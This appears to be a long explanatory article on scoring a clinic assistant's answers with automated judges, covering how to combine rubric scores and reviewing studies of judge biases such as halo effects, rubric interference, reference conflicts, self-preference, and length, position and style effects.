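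*InclusionMed* reports that HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench counts a case as successful only if the model passes every checkpoint. Their percentage scores therefore mean different things.

A rubric can also rank answers without weights. For essays with several scores, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. Under this rule, an answer scoring (1, 1, 1) beats both A and B, but A and B can't be ranked against each other. The rule avoids arbitrary trade-offs but leaves many pairs undecided, and an error in one score can leave a pair undecided when one answer is better.

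The full profile preserves the information that these methods discard. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above its search results, and found that the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available HealthBench points overall. They scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, so omissions were the larger problem. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of cited statements, and accuracy was unrelated to this support. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it.

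For the clinic, it makes sense to publish the profile and use a threshold to decide whether an answer can go to patients. A weighted sum is useful mainly when the developer is choosing between systems that pass the threshold.

### Learning the combination from human ratings

A developer can estimate how people combine the attributes instead of choosing weights. An early example is *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a method that first appeared in 2024. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with IT support assistants. Eight covered attributes such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth covered overall user satisfaction. Most used a scale from 1 to 4 with a description of each level.

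The method works in three steps:

1. For each question, the language model gives a probability for every possible rating.
2. A small neural network takes the probabilities from all nine questions and predicts how a particular person would rate the conversation. Some of its settings are common to all raters and others are specific to one person.
3. The final prediction is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

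If the network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the predicted rating is 2.9. Modelling each person separately matters because one may rarely give a 4 while another often does.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of ratings by 24 people and tested it on conversations with real users. Its root mean square error in predicting satisfaction was below 0.5 points, about half that of the language model's own rating. Correcting only the overall rating helped but still worked poorly, so the other eight questions supplied useful information.

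The network predicts how people will rate an answer, which may not be what an evaluator wants to reward. If raters are satisfied by fluent answers and rarely check the sources, a network trained on their ratings will give little weight to faithfulness. The trade-offs between attributes are also hard to see, because a neural network has no fixed weight for each one. A strict faithfulness threshold would still have to be applied separately.

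Later work has tested the effect of changes in the judges' scores or the rubric's wording and order. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combines several rubric-based judges and tests the combination on distorted scores, such as those from judges that become too harsh or avoid the ends of the scale. These distortions matter because a learned combination relies on each judge using the scale as it did in training. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) locks the rubric, then adjusts the distribution of scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its results stayed relatively stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric.

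### What makes a profile interpretable

More scores do not necessarily make a profile easier to understand. HealthBench has five attributes and seven themes, such as emergency referrals, which give 35 combinations. Even with a score for each, a reader who saw 0.62 for context awareness would not know what the answers had missed.

A score is easier to interpret if it counts something and the reader can see the cases behind it. Answer B's faithfulness of 0.5 means the page supports two of its four claims, and the report can list the other two. The clinic's staff can then check whether the illness exemption exists. If it does, they can add it to the page. Otherwise, the developer needs to stop the assistant from inventing it. With only a score of 7 out of 10 for "use of sources", they would not know which of these to do.

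The counts also show how much confidence to place in a score. A faithfulness score of 0.5 could come from one unsupported claim out of two or from 500 out of 1,000, and only the larger sample gives much evidence of how the assistant usually behaves.

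## Do judges score each attribute independently?

Separate scores are useful only if each one measures its own attribute. Suppose a judge gives the clinic's assistant high faithfulness scores because its answers are well written. The report will list faithfulness and clarity separately, but both scores will reflect the quality of the writing, and the staff won't learn that the assistant invents exemptions. This kind of error is called the halo effect, and psychologists had documented it in human raters by 1920.

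Some evaluations give judges little basis for scoring attributes independently. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of search methods for scientific questions, had one judge rate accuracy, completeness, faithfulness, relevance, clarity and overall quality. The judge saw the question and the answer but not the retrieved papers, and the prompt named the six attributes without defining them. Without the papers, the judge probably based both the faithfulness and accuracy scores on how plausible the answer sounded.

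### Why correlated scores are weak evidence

One way to test for independence is to check whether a judge's scores for different attributes rise and fall together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined GPT-4o's judgments of chatbot answers with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many scores. Correctness, completeness and style correlated strongly with the same underlying factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81), while safety and conciseness hardly correlated with it.

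An answer can be stylish and wrong, so correlated scores for style and correctness may reflect a halo effect, where one attribute influences the score for another. They may also reflect real differences between models. Even a perfect judge would give correlated scores if the models that get their facts right also write well, and stronger models usually do both. Human scores are correlated too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay scoring, Sunkavalli (2026) reports correlations of 0.54–0.74 between the scores that trained people gave to different traits of the same English essays, and attributes raw correlations like these mostly to real ability, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

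A better test needs texts that are good in one way and bad in another.

### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, find such texts among those that people have already scored on several attributes. Their measure, CorrGap, works as follows when the target attribute is faithfulness:

1. Convert the human scores for each attribute to percentiles, because people may give high scores more freely for one attribute than for another.
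2. For each text, calculate the difference between its faithfulness percentile and its average percentile on the other attributes.
3. Take all the texts with the same human faithfulness score. Put the half with the largest differences in a "divergent" group and the rest in a "similar" group. Repeat this for every possible score.
4. In each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's faithfulness scores and people's.
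5. Subtract one correlation from the other and ignore the sign.

For example, a summary might be at the 90th percentile for faithfulness and at the 20th, 30th and 40th for three other attributes. The difference is 90 − 30, or 60, so the summary would probably be in the divergent group. A judge that considers only faithfulness should do about equally well in both groups, but one influenced by writing quality should do worse in the divergent group, where good writing is a poor guide to faithfulness.

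Step 3 gives both groups the same mix of human faithfulness scores. Without it, one group might contain mostly top scores and the other a wide range, which would change the correlations even for an independent judge.

Li and Chaturvedi tried CorrGap on 1,600 news summaries, using two methods of scoring faithfulness (which the dataset calls consistency). In the first, a general judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The second was FActScore's method of checking each claim separately, which leaves little room for an overall impression to affect the score. The table gives the gaps, with correlations multiplied by 100.

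| Model | General judge | Claim-by-claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.4 | 5.0 |

Only the general judge's gaps were statistically significant. Without the matching in step 3, the gaps for claim-by-claim checking rose to 8.4 with Gemma and 11.5 with Qwen and became significant, but these two results were probably false positives.

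Mistakes in the human labels could also create a gap. A summary whose faithfulness people mis-scored is more likely to land in the divergent group, and even a perfect judge would disagree with its label. But such mistakes probably explain little of the gap, because the annotators agreed with one another about equally in the two groups. Li and Chaturvedi also take that result as a sign that the annotators had little halo themselves, which is less convincing because people who share the same halo would still agree.

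### How common the gap is

The wider test covered ten models, three ways of prompting them and four kinds of text: news summaries, conversation replies that should use a supplied fact, stories, and summaries of reviews. All 24 combinations of model and prompting method had a significant gap on at least one attribute. On news summaries, 22 of the 24 had significant gaps on all four attributes. Wherever a gap was significant, the judge did worse in the divergent group, as expected from a halo effect.

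The significance test may produce p-values that are slightly too low. In a control with purely random scoring errors, they averaged about 24%, whereas those from a well-calibrated test would average about 50%. This casts more doubt on borderline results than on gaps of 20 or more across 1,600 summaries.

Larger models usually agreed more closely with people but did not always have smaller gaps. When the judges reasoned before scoring, Llama 3.3 70B had an average gap of 18.3, compared with 16.6 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini had the best combination of accuracy and independence, with an average correlation of 43.3 and an average gap of 15.0.

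CorrGap is informative only alongside the judge's correlation with people, because a judge that gave scores at random would have a gap near zero. The smallest average gap in the test, 11.9, came from Llama 3.1 8B in a debate format, where its average correlation with people was only 21.4.

### Removing irrelevant evidence

A judge's written reasoning often shows where the halo effect comes from. In one case, Qwen3-32B gave a story a 2 for relevance to its prompt. Its reasoning was that the story lacked a clear narrative structure and jumped between events, which are faults of coherence rather than relevance. People had given the story a 3.

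Li and Chaturvedi's remedy, DimCheck, edits this reasoning. For each of the other attributes in turn, a model deletes any evidence that concerns that attribute but not the target. The judge then gives a new score based on the edited reasoning and the original text. Without the comments on structure, Qwen3-32B gave the story a 3.

| Model | Average gap, before → after | Average correlation with people, before → after |
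|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 → 16.4 | 41.5 → 42.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 → 14.2 | 40.4 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 → 13.9 | 40.7 → 40.4 |

The improvement is small. DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of the explanations, but only 8–10% of the scores changed, and all three models still had significant gaps on every attribute of the news summaries. One likely reason is that the judge still reads the whole text when it gives the new score, so the writing can still affect the score after remarks about it are deleted from the explanation.

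Editing is also slow. Judging the news summaries with Llama 3.3 70B took about 20 minutes on four graphics processors, and editing the reasoning took another 120 minutes. A smaller model trained to do the editing took about 20 minutes on one processor. Telling the judge to ignore the other attributes adds almost no time, but it slightly raised the average gap for two of the three models. For faithfulness, checking claims one by one looks more promising than either remedy.

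### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

A halo comes from other qualities of the answer. Verdicts can also change because of the other criteria in the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it in four ways:

- Expansion: compare the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict when the judge sees the full list
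- Subsetting: compare a shorter list with a longer one that includes it
- Reordering: shuffle the list
- Noise: add criteria from unrelated conversations

The table shows how often Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in the expansion test. The last column counts an answer only if none of its verdicts changed.

| Dataset | Scoring | Same verdict on a criterion | Same verdicts on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
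| HealthBench (medical) | Met or not met | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific) | 0 to 4 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (general) | 1 to 5 | 70.1% | 41% |

The 36% for HealthBench partly reflects the length of the lists, which the researchers capped at ten criteria. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same only 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the change, because the models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when they judged the same material again.

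Criteria interfered with each other more when more of them were scored together. On ResearchQA, the scores Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria together differed from those it gave when judging them separately by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. When the researchers added irrelevant criteria from other conversations, only 20% of the ResearchQA answers kept all their scores.

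Interference between attributes can also push their scores apart. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality when it judged the two attributes separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together. A halo would normally pull scores closer together, so looking only for scores that are too similar would miss this kind of error.

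The proposed remedy, SARA, trains a judge to reason about each criterion in a list as it would if given that criterion alone. The model first judges the whole list. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each part of that judgment given only the relevant criterion, and training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's. This requires no human labels. On ResearchQA, SARA raised the share of answers with fully matching verdicts from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench, the share for Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%.

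Matching the separate verdicts helps only if those verdicts are better. The paper compares both kinds of verdict with GPT-4.1's on HealthBench. Before training, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0%) than when it judged them together (81.5%). But Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3%, compared with 72.9% separately), and training lowered its agreement when judging them together to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes, so these results don't establish which verdicts were right. The paper acknowledges that related criteria can sometimes give a judge useful context.

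### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

Judging criteria separately prevents them from interfering with each other, but it can introduce false alarms. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct problems. A judge that used the whole rubric reported no more than about 15 problems, however many there were. Judging one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two problems even in dialogues that had none.

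The same study calls a judge's tendency to give similar scores across a rubric "criteria entanglement". To test for it, the researchers had a model rewrite pieces of creative writing to exploit it. The score rose by at least half a point for 19–38% of the rewritten pieces, depending on the judge, compared with 4–19% in a baseline without rewriting. Some of the rewritten pieces may have been real improvements, so this is weaker evidence than a test against human scores for each attribute.

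*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy and cost. It uses 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels and divided into nine sets. Three inexpensive language models judged every pair, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request.

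This gives 27 comparisons, one for each model on each set. In 16 of them, the two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points, allowing for sampling error, and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a clear difference. Using the whole rubric raised two models' accuracy on learners' essays by about six points. It lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions from Reddit, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. Only the gains on essays remained significant after the researchers corrected their main test for making 27 comparisons.

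The whole-rubric runs took place eight days after the others and used model names that don't specify a fixed version, so model updates could explain some of the changes. Neither method was clearly more accurate in general.

| Judge | Cost with separate requests | Cost with whole rubrics | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 44% |
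| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 19% |

Scoring the whole rubric at once took about a fifth as many requests as scoring each criterion separately, but cut the cost by less than half. Most of the cost came from the text the models generated, and they had to reason about every criterion either way. For a small evaluation, the saving is seldom large enough to determine which method to use.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which return probabilities instead of text and read all the criteria in one request. One of them, Jev, judged all 5,003 pairs for about six cents. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of the 27 comparisons when the language models judged criteria separately, and in three when they used whole rubrics. The researchers did not test whether a decision model's score for one criterion is influenced by the other criteria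 in the request.

Different judges made the same mistakes whether they received the criteria in separate requests or as a whole rubric. The researchers checked the language models' verdicts on Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with ordered levels. With separate requests, 96.0% of the verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With whole rubrics, 96.8% did. Some of these "errors" may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the criteria did not state.

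These results measure accuracy on each criterion, not halo. Two methods can match human labels equally often even if one gives scores that are too similar across attributes. A developer who needs only an overall score may therefore find the cheaper method sufficient, while one who publishes a separate score for each attribute has more reason to judge the attributes separately.

### Do judges have more halo than people?

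Sunkavalli's audit of 12 language models on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English is the main evidence that judges may not score each attribute independently. To separate real ability from halo, where one overall impression influences every score, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the trait. Sunkavalli then measured halo as the correlation across traits of the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a rater scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar, organisation and everything else, these differences correlate, which suggests halo.

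Sunkavalli preregistered the main comparison, which found an average halo of 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for trained people and narrowly met the planned threshold. But the judges' figure came from Brazilian essays and the human figure from American essays, scored on different sets of traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters.

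| Essay set | Judges' halo, range (median) | Two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. This contradicts the original comparison, but Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second check was not in the registered plan and was done after a result was known.

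The second check may also favour the judges. The statistical model estimated each essay's quality from the scores of 11 language models and two people. If a person disagreed with the language models about an essay as a whole, all of that person's trait scores would differ from the prediction in the same direction and look like halo. This could explain why the two people's figures were only 0.00–0.26 when the statistical model included no judges. Those figures may be too low, however, because with only two raters, an impression they share can be counted as the essay's quality.

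Sunkavalli also had six inexpensive judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate request for each trait. This reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. The comparison doesn't depend on human raters, since the same judges scored the same essays both ways. It was exploratory and small, but it is the most direct evidence here that separate requests make scores more independent.

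### From essays to answers based on documents

The size of the halo effect in essay scoring probably doesn't carry over to grounded answers. An essay judge has only the essay, and must form an overall impression to score traits such as organisation and style, whereas a faithfulness judge can compare specific claims with the supplied context. Sunkavalli also limited replies to 100 tokens, so the judges had no room to reason before scoring. Judges that list the evidence first may behave differently, although Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps in judges that did so.

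However, a halo effect may do more harm when judges score grounded answers than when they score essays. A student who organises an essay well often writes good sentences too, so letting one trait influence the other will often give roughly the right score. Language models can write fluent, relevant answers that their sources do not support, and a judge with a halo effect would miss these cases. The news summaries in the CorrGap test are closer to grounded answers than essays are, because each summary has a source article. But the other attributes in that test were relevance, coherence and fluency, so the results don't show whether a judge's view of correctness affects its faithfulness score.

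The clinic could test this on its own answers by changing one attribute at a time. While the page still lists 9:00, a judge that gives "It opens at 9:00" and "It opens at 8:00" the same faithfulness score is not scoring faithfulness separately from correctness. The developer could also reword a faithful answer clumsily, without changing its claims, and check whether its faithfulness score falls. Running both tests with a separate request for each attribute, then with the whole rubric in one request, would show whether separate requests are worth their extra cost for this assistant.

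## What biases an automated judge's verdict?

Random mistakes by a judge partly cancel out over many answers, but a bias, such as a halo effect, pushes scores in one direction however many answers the judge scores. A verdict can also depend on what the judge learned in training, which model wrote the answer, and how the answer looks.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference answer

When an automated judge scores answers against a reference or a document, the most important bias is its tendency to favor what it learned in training over that text. For example, a judge trained on data containing a clinic's old opening time might reject "8:00" even though it matches the reference answer.

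*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges on questions from four datasets. The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, then generated one answer to match the original reference and another to match the replacement. In one case, they changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A judge that follows its instructions should accept "There are 126" when the reference is 126 and reject it when the reference is 10.

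The table gives results for science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other answers of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference | Rejected answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
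| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The bias can lower or raise a correctness score. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that agreed with the swapped reference. The small Qwen model mostly erred by accepting answers that matched the original reference but contradicted the swapped one.

Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 points across the four datasets, while plausible replacements lowered it by 8 to 22 points. The smaller drops are probably a better guide to what happens when a real reference has changed since the judge's training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points with either kind.

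To test whether judges failed because the replacement reference contradicted their own answers, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the replacement reference. On Natural Questions, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. They conclude that judges can compare an answer with a reference, but override the reference when it contradicts their own answer.

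This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The original reference contradicted the judge's belief on these questions, so a judge that overrides such references should have done worse with the original than with the replacement. But the judges did about equally well with both. Their beliefs may have been weak, or both answers may have seemed plausible to them, as with "separationism" and "secularism".

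Other results support the explanation better. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and fell less on questions about fast-changing facts. A judge is therefore unlikely to reject a clinic's new opening hours, because it probably never learned the clinic's hours. A revised medical guideline is riskier, because the old advice may have appeared many times in the judge's training data.

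### Remedies and newer judges

Prompting helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, its loss on the science questions fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Showing it examples of swapped references did not help on these questions. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 17.8 points for plausible replacements but increased it to 66.2 for random ones. With a majority vote over several such attempts, the loss was 11.8 points for plausible replacements and 65.4 for random ones.

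The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge relied on its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, it identified the reference as wrong, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and marked an answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while a version trained to reason lost 13.8. Using a larger model did not reliably help by itself.

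In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic about newer models. In one of their examples, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". A passage recommended absurd treatments, including motor oil, and a model repeated them. GPT-4o, as the judge, noted that the answer agreed with the reference but marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful. An operator would want to catch that answer, but should do so with a separate safety score. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's average kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

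Sun and colleagues argue that stronger models may make the problem worse. When told to answer questions only from a passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what it had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it, the largest gap among the six models tested. But GPT-5.2 was answering multiple-choice questions, not grading. Sun and colleagues also cite its poor results when told to ignore a passage and answer from memory, but those results show too much reliance on the passage, the opposite of the fault they describe in judges. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence, and it suggests that some newer judges follow references well, at least for short factual answers.

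Neither study measured how often the same conflict distorts a claim-by-claim faithfulness score. If it does, the judge will pass true claims that the context does not support and fail supported claims that it would rate false without the context. Changing a fact in the documents can show whether a model used its sources. It can also test the judge, whose verdicts on the same answers should change with the documents.

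Judges can also rely on a reference too much. Li and colleagues found that some judges favour answers that resemble the reference and penalise valid answers that take another approach. A test set should therefore include several right answers to the same question, worded and organised differently.

### Does a judge favour answers from its own model?

Many developers use the same model to write answers and to judge them, so the judge may miss its own mistakes. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Eval-Pair Matrix* for answers based on supplied documents.

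The researchers took questions with human-written answers and supporting passages, and had a model change one important claim wherever it appeared in the passages. For instance, the original passages reported that attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US rose 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the altered passages gave 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing about the changes. An answer of 35% was faithful to the altered passages, but a judge with the originals should flag it.

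The table shows each judge's F1 score for detecting the planted errors in the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the researchers' checks.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.4% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 81.4% | 87.9% |

All three judges, including Grok itself, did worst on Grok's answers, so Grok's row alone doesn't show that it is especially bad at spotting its own errors. Those answers were harder to judge, perhaps because Grok declined or reported insufficient evidence for 24.7% of questions, compared with 5.4% for GPT. Comparing a judge's results on its own answers with its results on other models' answers therefore mixes bias with differences between the answers.

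Selvam and Ghosh therefore compare different judges on the same answer:

Difference = flag from the matching judge − average flag from the other two judges

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, so if Grok misses an error in its own answer and both other judges catch it, the difference is −1. Across all answers with the planted error, the difference averaged −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). Any tendency for judges to miss planted errors in their own model's answers was therefore small on average. The judges missed far more errors for other reasons, between 9% and 22% depending on the judge and the writer.

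The average is more informative than the results for each model, because some judges are stricter than others. Gemini was 6.0 points more likely than the other judges to catch a planted error in its own answers, but it also caught more errors than they did in GPT's and Grok's answers, so it was stricter in general. Averaging over all three models largely cancels such differences, because each model is the matching judge for about a third of the answers.

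### The false alarms that weren't

One difference remained among answers that avoided the planted error, where the matching judge raised flags 4.3 points less often than the other judges (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). A person reviewed 25 of the flags on these answers, which had all looked like false alarms at first. Of the 25, 22 identified another real error, two concerned answers that did contain the planted error, and one was unclear.

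The confusion arose because the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, while the judges had to flag any factual error. In one case, the planted claim concerned enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). GPT's answer did not repeat it, but credited the SEC with a lease accounting change that the passages attributed to another body. Grok correctly flagged the answer, but its flag counted as an error under the label.

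Selvam and Ghosh attribute the 4.3-point difference to this mismatch rather than to leniency. The mismatch explains why correct flags counted as false alarms, but all three judges were scored against the same labels, so it doesn't explain why the matching judge raised fewer flags. If most of the flags were right, the matching judge may have missed more of its own model's unplanned errors. The review was too small to settle this. It had one reviewer, and its sample was chosen to explain the flags, not to estimate how many were right. The study gives good evidence against a large self-preference on planted contradictions, but doesn't rule out a small one on other errors.

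Self-preference would raise the faithfulness score a judge gives its own model. Evaluators can control for this by having judges from several companies score the same answers and comparing their verdicts answer by answer.

### Self-preference in open-ended comparisons

Judges show much more self-preference when they have no documents to check. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

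These figures also depend on comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. The whole panel ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first overall, so its ranking of its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers is not by itself evidence of extreme bias. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competing answers, but the other judges placed it even lower.

A judge's apparent bias toward its own answers can also depend on whether it scores or ranks them. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that scores all answers harshly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above the others.

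Removing the scoring criteria left the effect about the same (1.26 places), and showing the writers' names reduced it by 0.09 places. Judges were therefore responding mainly to the answers themselves. The same preferences may shape how a model writes and how it judges, so it ranks answers like its own higher. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the judges or the rest of the panel ranked the answers more accurately.

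The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open models, using judges that never compared their own answers. On average, a judge gave its own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more of the possible support than the other judges gave those same answers. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi: the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have overstated the Qwen judge's bias, at 16 points, and missed the Yi judge's, because the Yi judge supported all the families about equally.

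Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word by word, and accounting for this predictability weakened the statistical link between family and preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues point out that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make the text more predictable and also lead the judge to rate it higher.

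A judge may also prefer its own inferior answer simply because the question is too hard for it to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly inferior one from another model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text, which removes most clues from style. When the source was hidden, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and how harshly each judge scored. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding who wrote an answer is therefore still sensible, though it won't remove a preference for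 familiar writing.

Checking a claim against a passage probably depends less on taste than choosing the best medical answer does, which would explain the smaller effect in the *Eval-Pair Matrix*. But the studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. For a rubric like the clinic's, the risk of bias is likely greater in scores for relevance or clarity than in scores for faithfulness.

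### Length, position and style

Judges either choose between two answers (pairwise judging) or score one answer at a time, and the same bias can affect the two methods differently. The table lists the possible effects of each bias and how to test for it.

| Bias | In pairwise choices | In single-answer scores | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually raises the longer answer's win rate | Can raise quality or completeness scores without adding useful facts | Add wordy but uninformative sentences to copies of some answers and judge them again |
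| Position | Raises the win rate of the answer in one place, often the first | Can raise or lower any score, depending on the order of the options or criteria | Swap the answers, or shuffle the options and criteria |
| Style | Raises the win rate of the more attractively formatted answer | Can raise scores for attributes unrelated to style | Judge the same content with and without formatting |

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured all three in pairwise choices by five judges from 2024 and 2025. Each bias score is the share of choices for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chooses the first kind.

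Style had the largest effect. When judges compared the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 in favour of formatting and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but that does not explain the whole preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five automated judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

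The five judges differed in whether they favoured longer answers. When one answer was a wordier version of the other, nearly three times as long, scores ranged from 0.44 in favour of the longer answer for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.12 in favour of the shorter one for Claude Sonnet 4. When the extra length was useful because the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

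In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The comparison doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so this association may partly reflect a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

Soumik calls position bias negligible because no judge's score exceeded 0.04, but the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Position may matter more when two answers differ and the choice is close. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points for the first answer. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the older judges they tested named a different winner in 55.4% of cases, and Gemma 2 did so in 78.8%. A judge choosing at random would do so in only half of cases, so Gemma 2 was largely choosing by position.

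Scoring one answer at a time avoids that problem but introduces another. The judge picks a score from a list, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour certain places on the list. They rotated the order of five possible scores so that each appeared equally often in every place, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

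If a rubric always listed the scores from 1 to 5, Gemma's bias would raise scores and GPT-OSS-20B's would lower them. The order of the options also changed which answer scored highest on 15–41% of prompts. The order of the criteria had an effect when a judge scored several at once. Averaging scores over a few random orders reduces these errors. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as averaging over ten.

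### How a correction can hide a real difference

Evaluators usually correct for position bias in pairwise judging by asking the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts agree, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the evaluator records a tie. This prevents an answer from winning because of its position, but it also discards any real preference in the pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

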